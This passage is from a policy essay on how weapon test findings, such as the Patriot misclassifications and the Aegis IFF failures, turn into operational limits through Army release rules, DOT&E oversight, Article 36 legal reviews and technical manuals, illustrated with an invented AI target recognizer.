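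The Navy's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), did not mention the identification system (IFF). It attributed the shootdown to a lack of joint training, too little "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up to stop a mistake) and poor cohesion in the strike group. Those were real causes, but an officer on another cruiser who read only the release would not learn that IFF could fail without the operators noticing.

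### Temporary faults and standing limits

The weaknesses in these cases are either standing limits, which last until somebody changes the software or the equipment's design, or temporary faults, which last until somebody repairs a particular device, perhaps in an hour. A manual can describe a standing limit, but a crew needs a status report to know whether its IFF is working tonight.

| Weakness | Kind | Who knew | Where the information stopped |
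|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot software classified some aircraft as missiles | Standing | Testers and developers, probably some users | Before training, tactics and unit procedures |
| Mode 4 IFF often failed to identify friendly aircraft | Standing | Staff who ran exercises and tests | Before anyone with the money to fix it acted |
| The Tornado's transponder did not answer | Temporary | Apparently nobody | In the aircraft, which gave the crew no warning |
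| Gettysburg's IFF display failed intermittently | Temporary, at least in appearance | Some watchstanders | In reports up the chain of command and at the change of watch |
| Aegis software had an IFF defect on many ships | Standing | Unclear; Eyer blames the Navy's engineers | Before the crew, if Eyer is right |

A standing limit may do harm only when it coincides with a temporary fault. The broad Patriot criteria did not endanger aircraft that answered in Mode 4, and tighter criteria would have made a broken transponder less dangerous. A limit statement should therefore list any equipment the recognizer depends on and specify what the crew should do without it. Somebody must then tell each new watch whether that equipment is working.

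The intermittent failures on Gettysburg show how hard it can be for one ship's crew to tell a hardware fault from a software defect. A sailor who sees IFF replies disappear and return will reasonably suspect a loose connection or a failing part. If the same thing happens on many ships, a software defect is more likely, but engineers can compare ships only if crews report the failures.

### Whether better wording would have prevented the losses

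The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have carried a card like this one:

> Patriot may classify a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft is descending toward you and does not answer an IFF query, perhaps because its transponder is broken. You are more likely to make this mistake if you have no Mode 1 codes or no direct link to battalion headquarters. Delay firing for as long as you safely can, ask the neighboring battery about friendly aircraft, and watch for a change in the classification.

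Whether the card would have helped depends partly on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence put it at about one minute, and Hawley at less than ten seconds, though they may have been timing different parts of the engagement. If the crew had a minute, the card could well have saved the aircraft, because the British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten seconds would hardly have been long enough to consult anyone.

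Even with a minute, the card would have conflicted with years of training to fire early. The crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. The rules of engagement would still have permitted the shot. Tighter classification criteria would have been more dependable, because they would have worked even if the crew had never read the card. A rule requiring further evidence of a missile would also have helped, but it would have slowed the response to a real one.

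Better information for the Tornado's own crew might have done as much. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Either could have prompted the crew to use those procedures. The board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

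The card would not have covered the F/A-18, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. A warning that covered both mistakes would have had to draw on the test findings, not just the Tornado's loss. Patriot crews had presumably heard about the Tornado by 2 April, so knowing in general that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles was probably not enough to prevent the second loss. Public accounts contain too little about that crew's decision to judge whether a more specific warning would have prevented it.

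On Gettysburg, the handover between watches lacked a warning that IFF was unreliable that night and an instruction to check any unknown contact with the carrier by voice before firing. That message would have corrected the false belief directly and taken almost no effort. The best argument against relying on it is the investigators' conclusion, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after an airman radioed "Stop shooting at us".

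The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed would also have weakened the handover message, because a broken IFF system is no reason to hold fire if no friendly aircraft are in the air. The new watch needed an accurate list of the jets still flying as well as a warning about the equipment.

Aegis has an automatic safeguard, but it does not remove the need for either. According to Eyer, the system sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid Mode 5 reply. But if the software delays the reply, the system treats a friendly jet like a missile that cannot answer. The safeguard then fails at the same time as the display, and a crew that trusts the safeguard has even less reason to use the radio.

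## Who turns test results into operational guidance

In the US Army, a test finding goes through several offices before a crew can act on it, and most of them can issue warnings but cannot prohibit anything. The findings about Patriot's software got through only some of these offices before the 2003 shootdowns. The Army's fielding documents have a place for limitations, and a general has to sign for them. But the Army designed the documents mainly for correctable faults, and they are poorly suited to untested conditions.

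### The offices between the test range and the crew

A contractor usually develops the system, and a program office buys it and delivers it to units. Each service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, oversees the testing of selected programs and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. Another office represents the future users. In the Army, the Training and Doctrine Command long had this role, helping set requirements and running the schools. Tactics developers work out how to fight with the system, weapons schools train expert instructors, and unit trainers prepare the crews.

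The table draws mainly on the U.S. Army's *AR 700–142* (2013), an older edition of the rules for releasing equipment to units. The rows for tactics developers, weapons schools and unit trainers describe common American practice, which varies by service.

| Office | What it receives | What it writes | Whether it may say "do not use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requirements and its own test data | Technical data, draft manuals | No; it can warn the program office |
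| Program office | The developer's data and the test agency's evaluation | Fielding plan, list of shortfalls | In part; it can hold the system back or restrict its release |
| ATEC | The system and an approved test plan | Evaluation, safety documents, a position on release | Not to units in the field, but a full release needs its safety confirmation |
| DOT&E | The services' test plans and data | Reports to the secretary and Congress | No; but a major program needs its report before full-rate production |
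| User representative | The release proposal and supporting evidence | Requirements, doctrine, courses | It can refuse equipment for its schools |
| Tactics developers | Test results, intelligence, reports from units | Tactics publications | Rarely; most of what they write is advice |
| Weapons schools | Tactics publications, some test data | Courses for instructors | No |
| Unit trainers | Manuals, courses, unit procedures | Training plans and drills | No, though they may decline to certify a crew |
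| Receiving commander | Fielding plan, list of shortfalls | Signed acceptance or refusal, local orders | Yes, for the command's own units |

ATEC sends its evaluation to the program manager, who tells the receiving command about the shortfalls. The program manager is therefore the main person turning test results into operational guidance, which is awkward because their job is to deliver the system.

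Under the 2013 rules, the user representative could accept performance below any requirement except the key ones if Army headquarters agreed. It could also rewrite a requirement that was too difficult or expensive to meet. Rewriting it may be sensible, but anyone who later compared the system with the new requirement would find no shortfall.

### How a receiving commander accepts a limitation

The Army calls its decision to give equipment to units a materiel release. A full release means that the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. If it falls short, the Army can grant a conditional release. Under the 2013 rules, this worked as follows:

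1. The program manager listed every shortfall in a "get-well plan", with an interim workaround, a date for the correction, the office that had raised the problem and the state of the funding.
2. The program manager restricted the release to a specific quantity, location and application.
3. The receiving command had 45 days to respond. To accept, a general or civilian equivalent had to sign a statement accepting the conditions, and the command had to explain why it needed the equipment urgently.
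4. The program manager then had three years to correct the shortfalls.

The commander could refuse. If the command later denied the program manager more time for a correction, the approving authority could revoke the release, and the Army would then have to suspend the equipment immediately. Deployed units could get equipment through an urgent release, which also needed a general's signature. The program manager first had to disclose all known operational limitations and restrictions on use. An earlier U.S. Army rule, from 2002, required a signed comparison of actual and required capabilities so that the receiving command could judge the operational impact.

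This is much closer to a limit statement than anything in Directive 3000.09. It would still handle the invented recognizer from the second section poorly, because a release condition had to be correctable, measurable and tied to a stated requirement. If the requirement was for all-weather recognition, the lack of snow trials would be a shortfall, and the plan could list "identify targets by other means" as the workaround. If the requirement mentioned only day and night, the recognizer could get a full release that didn't mention snow.

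Conditions could also lapse while the shortfall behind them remained. If attempts to fix a shortfall had failed, the approving authority could accept it and convert the release to a full one. Equipment under an urgent release could also stay in a theater of war after the unit that had accepted it went home. The rules did not treat the change of ownership as a new release, so the incoming general might never sign an acceptance.

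A software update needed ATEC's evaluation if it changed more than 25% of the lines of source code, or if the responsible office judged that it affected safety or suitability, among other criteria. Smaller updates could be released with statements from other offices and no ATEC report. Retraining a recognizer can change its error rates without changing any source code. A careful official would have sent version 2.2 back to the testers because suitability included effectiveness, but the 25% rule would not have required it.

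ATEC's safety documents carry limits too. According to ATEC's *Safety Verification*, a safety release lets soldiers use equipment that the Army has not yet fielded. It applies to a specific event, time and place, includes operational limits, and takes account of weather and terrain. A safety confirmation supports the decision to field the equipment. It gives the program office the testers' findings, classifies the remaining hazards and states whether the system met its safety requirements. When a unit keeps equipment after a trial, the confirmation replaces the release, so the unit may lose the document that was most explicit about conditions just as it starts to use the equipment in operations. Both documents deal largely with hazards such as radiation, noise and electric shock, so an evaluator could reasonably leave out a 9% false declaration rate.

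### What happened to a sentence about Patriot

DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, part of its 2010 annual report, covered an operational test of new Patriot software. The test ran from November 2009 to July 2010 and connected real Patriot equipment to simulated targets. The report said that total system performance against five types of target "could not be determined". There were no data on how well Patriot's interceptors destroyed anti-radiation and air-to-surface missiles, and the Army's project office had not run the necessary simulations for cruise missiles, fixed-wing aircraft and drones.

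The gap was in lethality, not recognition. Total performance is roughly a product:

P(target destroyed) = P(detected) × P(correctly classified, if detected) × P(destroyed, if engaged)

Suppose the test had found values of 0.95 and 0.90 for the first two terms, which cover the radar and the software. Their product is 0.855, so the chance of destroying the target could have been anything from zero to 85.5%.

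The report's executive summary left the sentence out and listed successful flight tests, including one from December 2009 in which Patriot fired three interceptors at a cruise missile target. The main text explains that the Army had set those interceptors not to kill the target. The report's description of Patriot's mission said that commanders could use the system to defend against missiles and aircraft in all weather. An officer who read only the summary and the mission description would have concluded that tests had shown Patriot to be effective against cruise missiles.

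A summary that kept the warning but shortened it to "testing against some threats is incomplete" would still have failed most readers.

| Reader | What the reader needs | What the short version drops |
|---|---|---|
| Program office | To know which simulations to run and which data to collect first | The two reasons for the gap |
| User representative | To know which requirements have no evidence behind them | The five target types |
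| Tactics developers | To know whether they can work out how many interceptors to fire | That the gap is in lethality |
| Targeting and planning staff | A blank marked "no data", so that nobody carries over an old figure | The software version |
| Commander placing the batteries | To know where to arrange a second defense | The five target types |
| Crew | To know whether to fire | The full sentence did not cover this either |

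Somebody would have had to add the instructions for the last two readers. An invented version might read:

> We do not know how often **Patriot with software build 6.5** destroys cruise missiles, aircraft, drones, anti-radiation missiles or air-to-surface missiles. Commanders should not assume a kill rate for these threats and should arrange a second defense where they expect them. Crews should engage them as their orders allow and be ready to fire again. This notice ends when the project office supplies kill rates for all five.

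The crew should still fire at a cruise missile, because an interceptor with an unknown chance of success is better than none. The instruction for snow on the invented recognizer's card was the opposite, because an unknown error rate there could mean attacks on trucks. Whoever turns "unknown" into guidance has to know the consequences of a mistake, because the word does not imply any particular action.

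The 2010 report also recommended that the Army supply kill probabilities for all required threats before operational tests. DOT&E's *Patriot*, in the 2013 annual report, no longer listed that recommendation as open, so the Army had presumably dealt with it, but a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target was still outstanding. The 2013 report said that performance had improved against some threats and worsened against others, and referred readers to a classified report for the details. A trainer without access to that classified report would have learned that there was a problem but not which threats it concerned.

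The tactics developers also had too little evidence, because the Army had not thoroughly examined its procedures before writing tactics for the newer software. DOT&E found that the resulting procedures reduced performance against some threats. Training was inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous operational tests.

### The cut to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. In it he argued that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

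The office has since regained some positions. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group went from 19 positions to four and then five. DOT&E also cut its oversight list from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programs per civilian position before the staff cut, nearly six just after it and just under four in January. These ratios make the present office look better staffed than it is, because the memo also ended its contractor support.

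Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quoted more of GAO's findings in an August letter to Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). DOT&E's remaining officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. For about two months they could not access a central, contractor-managed store of test data. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". This may be the most serious effect for validity limits, since no later office can turn an unrecorded finding into guidance. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes were on the oversight list.

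On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived copies, the Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security, though the files themselves were still online on 17 August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers the objections in Congress. The security argument has some merit, because an enemy can also read that Patriot is unproven against cruise missiles. But the public reports already left the most sensitive details to classified ones, and they gave trainers and allies an easy way to learn that a problem existed.

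DOT&E also produced the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. The testing duties in Directive 3000.09 apply as well, and NSPM-11's deadline for standardized AI testing methods passed on 3 October 2026. These documents cover how to test a recognizer, but a unit still needs someone to turn the findings on its own recognizer into instructions.

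### Faster fielding

In July 2026 the Army replaced its materiel release process, which by then was in a newer regulation, AR 770-3. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, described the old process as full of paperwork that duplicated other reviews. Programs now select the requirements relevant to them instead of starting from a long checklist, and they agree early with safety, test and logistics offices on what evidence a release will need. In a six-month pilot with 26 programs, one drone program delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner.

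Portfolio acquisition executives now decide whether to release equipment and are also responsible for delivering it. The Army argues that one person should answer for the whole decision, but that person also has a strong reason to judge a shortfall acceptable. These executives also work with the command that sets requirements, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. This could bring in users' concerns earlier, or it could leave fewer people able to object. It is unclear whether a receiving general must still sign for each condition.

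Sumpter (2025) wrote in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* that ATEC had also removed "restrictive language" from its safety releases and now gives unit commanders an assessment of each hazard with and without precautions. Soldiers can search the releases in an online repository. These changes could help a commander more than a flat prohibition would. But some releases no longer expire unless the hardware or software changes, which suits an electrical hazard better than a recognizer's error rates.

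The largest change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still in preparation. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to speed up the services' adoption of drones and other autonomous systems. He wants to combine procurement with operations, connect operators directly with engineers and move decisions closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

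Counter-drone weapons are moving even faster. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Hegseth's memo of 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. The corrected version also dropped a line about a fielding review, possibly as a side effect of removing references to the lawyer who would have helped with it. Recording the risks of delay is reasonable, since drones can kill people while a request awaits approval. But if nobody keeps a similar record of the risks of approval, an officer who asks for trials in snow will have more to explain than one who skips them.

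The Patriot's clock error supports part of the case for speed, because the corrected software reached Dhahran one day too late. A direct connection between engineers and batteries might have got it there in time. Speed also matters for learned recognizers, which may need retraining whenever the enemy adapts. Limits passed through a long chain of offices would then apply to a version that crews no longer use.

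But the Patriot engineers also left crews without usable instructions while the fix was on its way. Engineers busy with the next version may not have time to write instructions for the current one, and operators may not know which conditions to ask about. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cut to DOT&E could speed up fielding but warned of losing independent oversight. Removing a reviewer who only repeats another office's work does little harm, but the same cut could also remove the one person who would have noticed the empty row for snow. The Pentagon has not published an analysis that distinguishes between these two kinds of reviewer.

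### Who answers for a model's limits

Britain gives this job to a specific authority for military aircraft, though not for recognizers as such. Each aircraft type has a Release to Service, a document that sets the limits within which crews may fly it. It is issued by an authority on the operating service's side, not by the team that buys the aircraft. The system also allows a "clearance with limited evidence", which alerts users to a permission based on thin testing. American program offices can also restrict use, but the Army's conditions were meant to end within three years, while the British document stays with the aircraft throughout its service. However, the Release to Service mainly covers airworthiness, so an aircraft could comply with it even if its recognizer mistook buses for tanks.

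JSP 936 makes senior officers answerable for AI across many systems, but that duty does not make anyone responsible for keeping one recognizer's card up to date. If any armed force has created a post for that job, it has not widely publicized it. The US program manager comes closest to having this job under the 2013 release rules, but only for shortfalls on the get-well plan.

Such a post would need access to the test data, the authority to change a limit within days, and contact details that a brigade staff could easily find. The program office could hold the post if the test agency had to approve each change, since neither has both the evidence and the authority. Hegseth also wants new career fields for people who operate autonomous systems, and officers trained in both testing and operations would be good candidates for the post.

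## Attaching conditions in the legal review of a weapon

Under the Army's release rules, units could receive the hypothetical recognizer without any mention of snow if its requirements covered only day and night. A legal review is broader, because lawyers must consider whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some circumstances. If so, they can approve it on condition that nobody uses it in those circumstances.

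### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing.

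More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few are known to follow Article 36. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Russell Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Others may do so without disclosing it.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Kathleen Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), dates the formal US procedure to 1974, three years before the Protocol. The ICRC argues that all states must review new weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan accepts a narrower duty, to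 review a weapon against the law of war before fielding it. The disagreement has little effect while the United States reviews its weapons anyway, but a government can change a policy more easily than it can leave a treaty.

Countries also differ in what they review. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means or methods of warfare in general, so its lawyers may never see a recognizer that only helps a headquarters build its target list. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists target acquisition equipment and software for processing target data as needing review. Buchan would also include Lavender and Gospel in legal reviews. Israel used these systems to suggest people and buildings in Gaza as targets, and human analysts checked the suggestions.

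### Where a review depends on test evidence

Colonel Damian Copeland, a senior official for international law in the Australian Defence Force, described the usual steps in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), on autonomous weapon systems. For the invented recognizer they would go roughly like this:

1. **Decide whether the item needs a review.** This depends on the country's definitions and on whether the recognizer is part of a weapon. Test results do not matter yet.
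2. **Look for a specific ban or restriction**, such as the treaty rules on blinding lasers. No such rule covers software that recognizes armored vehicles.
3. **Apply the general prohibitions.** One forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The lawyer now needs error rates, and the day and night figures suggest that a crew can direct the weapon. There are no figures for snow.
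4. **Apply national policy**, which may be stricter than the law.

The legal review of a weapon usually leaves out the rules that govern particular attacks. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Lawyers have traditionally left these judgments to commanders, who can see the situation, such as whether there is a village behind a ridge. But a commander may not know that the recognizer mistakes 9% of trucks for armored vehicles at night.

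Copeland therefore proposed adding a "functional" step to the review of autonomous weapons. Reviewers identify the legal rules that govern each targeting function, decide what standard of performance those rules require, and examine test results from realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. They may find that the software can perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another. Australia added this step to its review guide and planned to try it out for 12 to 24 months from March 2024. The step would suit the invented recognizer, but a state might not apply it if a human operator approved every target.

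The lawyers also need access to the evidence. Lawand recommends that they be able to order tests, and a 1979 US Army regulation required developers to run experiments at the request of the Army's top lawyer. British reviewers receive trial results and computer modeling, and cite them in footnotes to their advice. The procurement team then checks that the reviewers have understood the system.

However, a review considers only a weapon's normal or expected use, which the lawyers will usually learn from the office buying it. If the office describes the recognizer as a desert system, the lawyers may have no reason to ask about snow. The review would then have the same gap as the Army's release process, unless the approval was limited to deserts.

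### Approval, refusal and conditions

A reviewer can approve a weapon, refuse it, ask for changes or approve it with conditions. Lawand argues that development or purchase should stop if the review finds the weapon prohibited. If only some uses are unlawful, the reviewer can restrict those uses, and the restrictions should go into the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures.

The national texts are less definite about where a condition should go. Sweden's ordinance requires reviewers to urge design changes, alternative weapons or limits on operational use when a project fails to meet legal requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence says that reviews may record limitations on use, but it does not say which document should repeat them. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful "with the following employment considerations". In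 the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires training and doctrine that cover an autonomous system's limitations, so American lawyers can at least direct a condition to those materials.

Writers tend to explain conditional approval with hypothetical weapons. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer therefore gives commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. A real checklist would need to specify a speed and define bad weather. Otherwise, it would be as hard to follow as the Patriot warning about "very long run times".

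A researcher looking for an example of a conditional approval could start with American or Swedish files. Lawand reported in 2006 that most US reviews were unclassified and available under the Freedom of Information Act, and that Swedish reports came under a similar law. Both countries can withhold sensitive information, which for a recognizer would probably include its error rates and the circumstances in which it was not tested. Outsiders might therefore learn that a review had attached a condition but be unable to judge whether the tests justified it.

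States have no duty to publish their findings, and secrecy can hide the fact that no review took place. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, describes a British case in which the minister Nick Harvey had to apologize when it emerged that a legal review of depleted uranium munitions had never happened. Harvey said the error had been made in good faith and ordered a review.

### A condition for the invented recognizer

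A conditional approval for the recognizer could read as follows:

> **The armored-vehicle recognizer, software version 2.1, is approved with conditions until 30 June 2027.**  
> **Evidence.** In trials without snow, the recognizer wrongly declared 12 of 600 trucks to be armored vehicles by day and 9 of 100 by night. Testers ran no trials in snow and used only trucks as non-targets.  
> **Day, no snow.** The operator must check the image before any attack on a declared target.  
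> **Night, no snow.** The operator must check the image and confirm the target with a second sensor.  
> **Any snow, falling or on the ground in view.** Nobody may attack on the basis of a declaration. Operators must identify targets by other means.  
> **Distribution.** Before any unit receives the recognizer, the program manager must put these conditions in its manual and training course, send them to every headquarters that will write orders for its use, and confirm to the reviewing lawyers that this is done.  
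> **New review.** The program manager must return the recognizer to the lawyers before anyone uses a modified or retrained version, uses it in snow, or uses it to find another type of target.

Article 36 requires the lawyer to determine whether using the recognizer in snow would be prohibited, and the lawyer cannot do that without evidence. A lawyer might object to the snow condition because nobody has shown that such use is prohibited, but its lawfulness is also unproven. The condition allows the weapon to enter service elsewhere in the meantime. An army that expects to fight in the Arctic might sensibly delay the whole approval instead, until testers have run trials in snow.

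The night condition depends more on judgment. The law of war sets no maximum false declaration rate, so the reviewer must decide whether 9% is too high. Requiring a second sensor is a sensible precaution if one is available and can catch many of the mistakes. The image check matters even by day because it is the main protection for buses and tractors, which the tests did not include.

### Who keeps the condition and whom it binds

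Once the lawyers have signed a review, its conditions can easily end up with nobody responsible for them. In Britain, two military lawyers sign each review, but they normally serve three-year tours, while a weapon may stay in service for decades. The British text assigns nobody to check that a limitation has reached the crews. A 2005 Australian instruction required the head of the military legal service to keep a register of all reviews, which preserves a record of the conditions but doesn't get them to the crews.

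The Pentagon's November 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons also focuses on lawyers. According to Vincent, it directs military organizations to send completed legal reviews to the Office of the General Counsel through the joint task force's legal adviser. That could help the Pentagon's lawyers keep reviews consistent, but crews would still need their manuals or orders to include any conditions the reviews set.

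The draft above makes the program manager responsible for distribution because the manager's office controls the manual and knows which units have the weapon. The lawyers should have authority over the condition itself, since a program manager under pressure to deliver might relax it. Legal advisers at headquarters could then check that orders include it. Article 82 of the Protocol already requires states to make such advisers available to commanders. Buchan quotes participants at a 2023 expert meeting who wanted weapon users and their legal advisers to know the operational conditions and threats for which reviewers had assessed an autonomous weapon.

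Britain also allows oral reviews when it needs equipment urgently, with fuller written advice to follow. This is reasonable if troops are in danger, but until the written advice arrives, the people writing the manual have no text to copy.

A condition in a legal file does not normally bind a field commander by itself, because it is advice or a decision addressed to the acquiring organization. It becomes binding when someone with authority over the commander puts it in an order, a mandatory procedure or the rules of engagement. The wording also matters, because a commander could read Australia's "employment considerations" as points to weigh but could not read "nobody may attack on the basis of a declaration" that way.

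The underlying law binds the commander with or without a condition, so an indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if the risk does not appear in the review. A condition can also affect what precautions the law requires, because a commander who knows that nobody has tested the recognizer in snow has a clear reason to seek other evidence. A commander who never receives the condition may not know that other evidence is necessary.

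### When a software update reopens the review

Lawand recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon or when new evidence about its performance appears, including after purchase. National rules differ in ways that matter for a recognizer. The table uses the British text and the older rules that Lawand quotes, some of which may have changed. The last two columns apply the wording of these rules to the invented recognizer.

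| Rule | What reopens a review | Retraining on snow scenes | First use of version 2.1 in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2016 | Any change in use or capability | Yes, if it changes what the recognizer can do | Probably, as a change in use |
| US Air Force, 1994 | Modification of the weapon | Yes, if retraining counts as modification | Not by itself |
| Norway, 2003 | A significant change in circumstances | If error rates change significantly | Arguably |
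| Belgium, 2002 | New relevant information | Yes, once there are new test results | Only if it produces new information |

Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, including monitoring in service. Buchan thinks continuous review is excessive and would require a new review only after a material change. Changing defensive software so that it could attack enemy networks would count as a material change, but giving a drone a lighter body to save fuel would not.

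This is a sensible rule for hardware, but it is harder to apply to a retrained recognizer because nobody can tell from the size of the update whether the change is material. Testers have to measure the error rates again, and small samples may not settle the question. Suppose version 2.2 wrongly declares 18 of 600 trucks by day, compared with 12 of 600 for version 2.1. The measured rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors:

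z = (0.03 − 0.02) / √(0.025 × 0.975 × 2/600) ≈ 1.1

Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 3,800 trucks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

They can do better by running both versions on the same images. If version 2.2 repeated all 12 earlier mistakes and made six new ones, the two versions would disagree on six images, and version 2.2 would be wrong on all of them. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of six disagreements all going the same way would be 1 in 32. Developers must not train on these images, or the new version could score well on the test without being any better in the field.

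A full legal review of every update would be slow, and crews might have to keep using a worse version while they waited. A practical compromise is to retest every retrained version but send the lawyers only a short comparison if the error rates and intended uses stay within the limits they approved. The lawyers would reopen the full review if a rate exceeded its limit or the office wanted to remove a condition, such as the one on snow. The draft condition is stricter, which is safer for a first approval but may become impractical if developers retrain the recognizer every week.

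### Whether reviews can handle learned recognizers

Buchan sees several difficulties in reviewing AI. Developers cannot always explain why a model behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may be incomplete or biased, and a system that keeps learning in service may change after the review. An enemy may also tamper with the software or disguise a school bus as a military vehicle. If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers on these points, Buchan would let the reviewers impose strict conditions, such as restricting the system to predictable environments or requiring direct human control. If such conditions would not be enough, the reviewers could refuse approval.

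The lack of an explanation is a weaker objection when the tests match the intended use. Correctly rejecting 588 of 600 independently chosen trucks is good evidence about similar trucks in similar conditions, even if nobody understands the model. The objection is much stronger in untested conditions, where an explanation might have given the lawyer some reason to expect the same performance. For most recognizers, the problem of learning in service is simple to solve by forbidding it and treating every retrained model as a new version. Enemy deception is harder to deal with because testers can measure performance only against the disguises they think to include.

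Other critics doubt that national reviews are an adequate safeguard. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) pointed out that no established international standards exist for conducting them and no international body checks compliance. SIPRI (2015), a Stockholm research institute, also noted the lack of oversight. Even a well-designed functional step will not help if a state skips it or accepts weak evidence.

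Governments have responded mainly by comparing procedures. In 2015 Britain hosted what it called the first international forum on weapon reviews, with 14 states as the main participants, and France has proposed that states jointly define best practices. Comparing procedures could spread useful methods, such as testing across different kinds of terrain, but it does not let outsiders check a particular review. States could go further by publishing some of the conditions they attach while keeping the error rates secret. A rule that operators must check every image would give an enemy little help if published, but the snow condition would have to stay as secret as the crew's card.

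## Writing limits into manuals and making them binding

The draft legal condition for the invented recognizer required the program manager to put the snow rule in its manual. But manuals contain advice as well as rules, and whether a crew has to follow the snow rule depends on how the writers label it. Civil aviation offers the strictest model, because a limit in an airliner's flight manual binds the pilot by law.

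### What the labels mean

US military manuals use three standard labels for text that readers must not miss. A warning marks a procedure or condition that could injure or kill people if ignored. A caution concerns damage to equipment or a loss of mission effectiveness, and a note highlights something essential without tying it to a particular harm. Writers must keep all three short, but a warning or caution must state the hazard and its result unless these are obvious, so "do not use in snow" would not be enough. Under *MIL-STD-38784A*, a Pentagon standard for technical manuals, any manual with warnings or cautions also needs a safety summary. The standard's newer edition is the Department of Defense's *General Style and Format Requirements for Technical Manuals* (2020).

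A limitation is a boundary that the crew may not cross, such as a maximum speed. *MIL-PRF-63029J*, the specification for Army aircraft operator's manuals, supplies a standard statement that crews must observe limitations. They must also follow procedures, unless multiple emergencies, "adverse weather, terrain, etc." make it necessary to modify them.

If the manual's writers put the snow rule among the procedures, a crew could argue that snow counts as adverse weather and that this exception excuses them from following the rule. The writers can avoid this by putting the rule among the limitations, where the exception doesn't apply.

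The labels also determine who decides. *AIRWorks* (2023), a briefing on drones from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), describes limitations as strict. Warnings, cautions and notes inform operators of the remaining risk so that they can decide what to do. An office that issues a warning about snow therefore leaves the decision to the operator, who probably knows less about the tests than anyone else involved.

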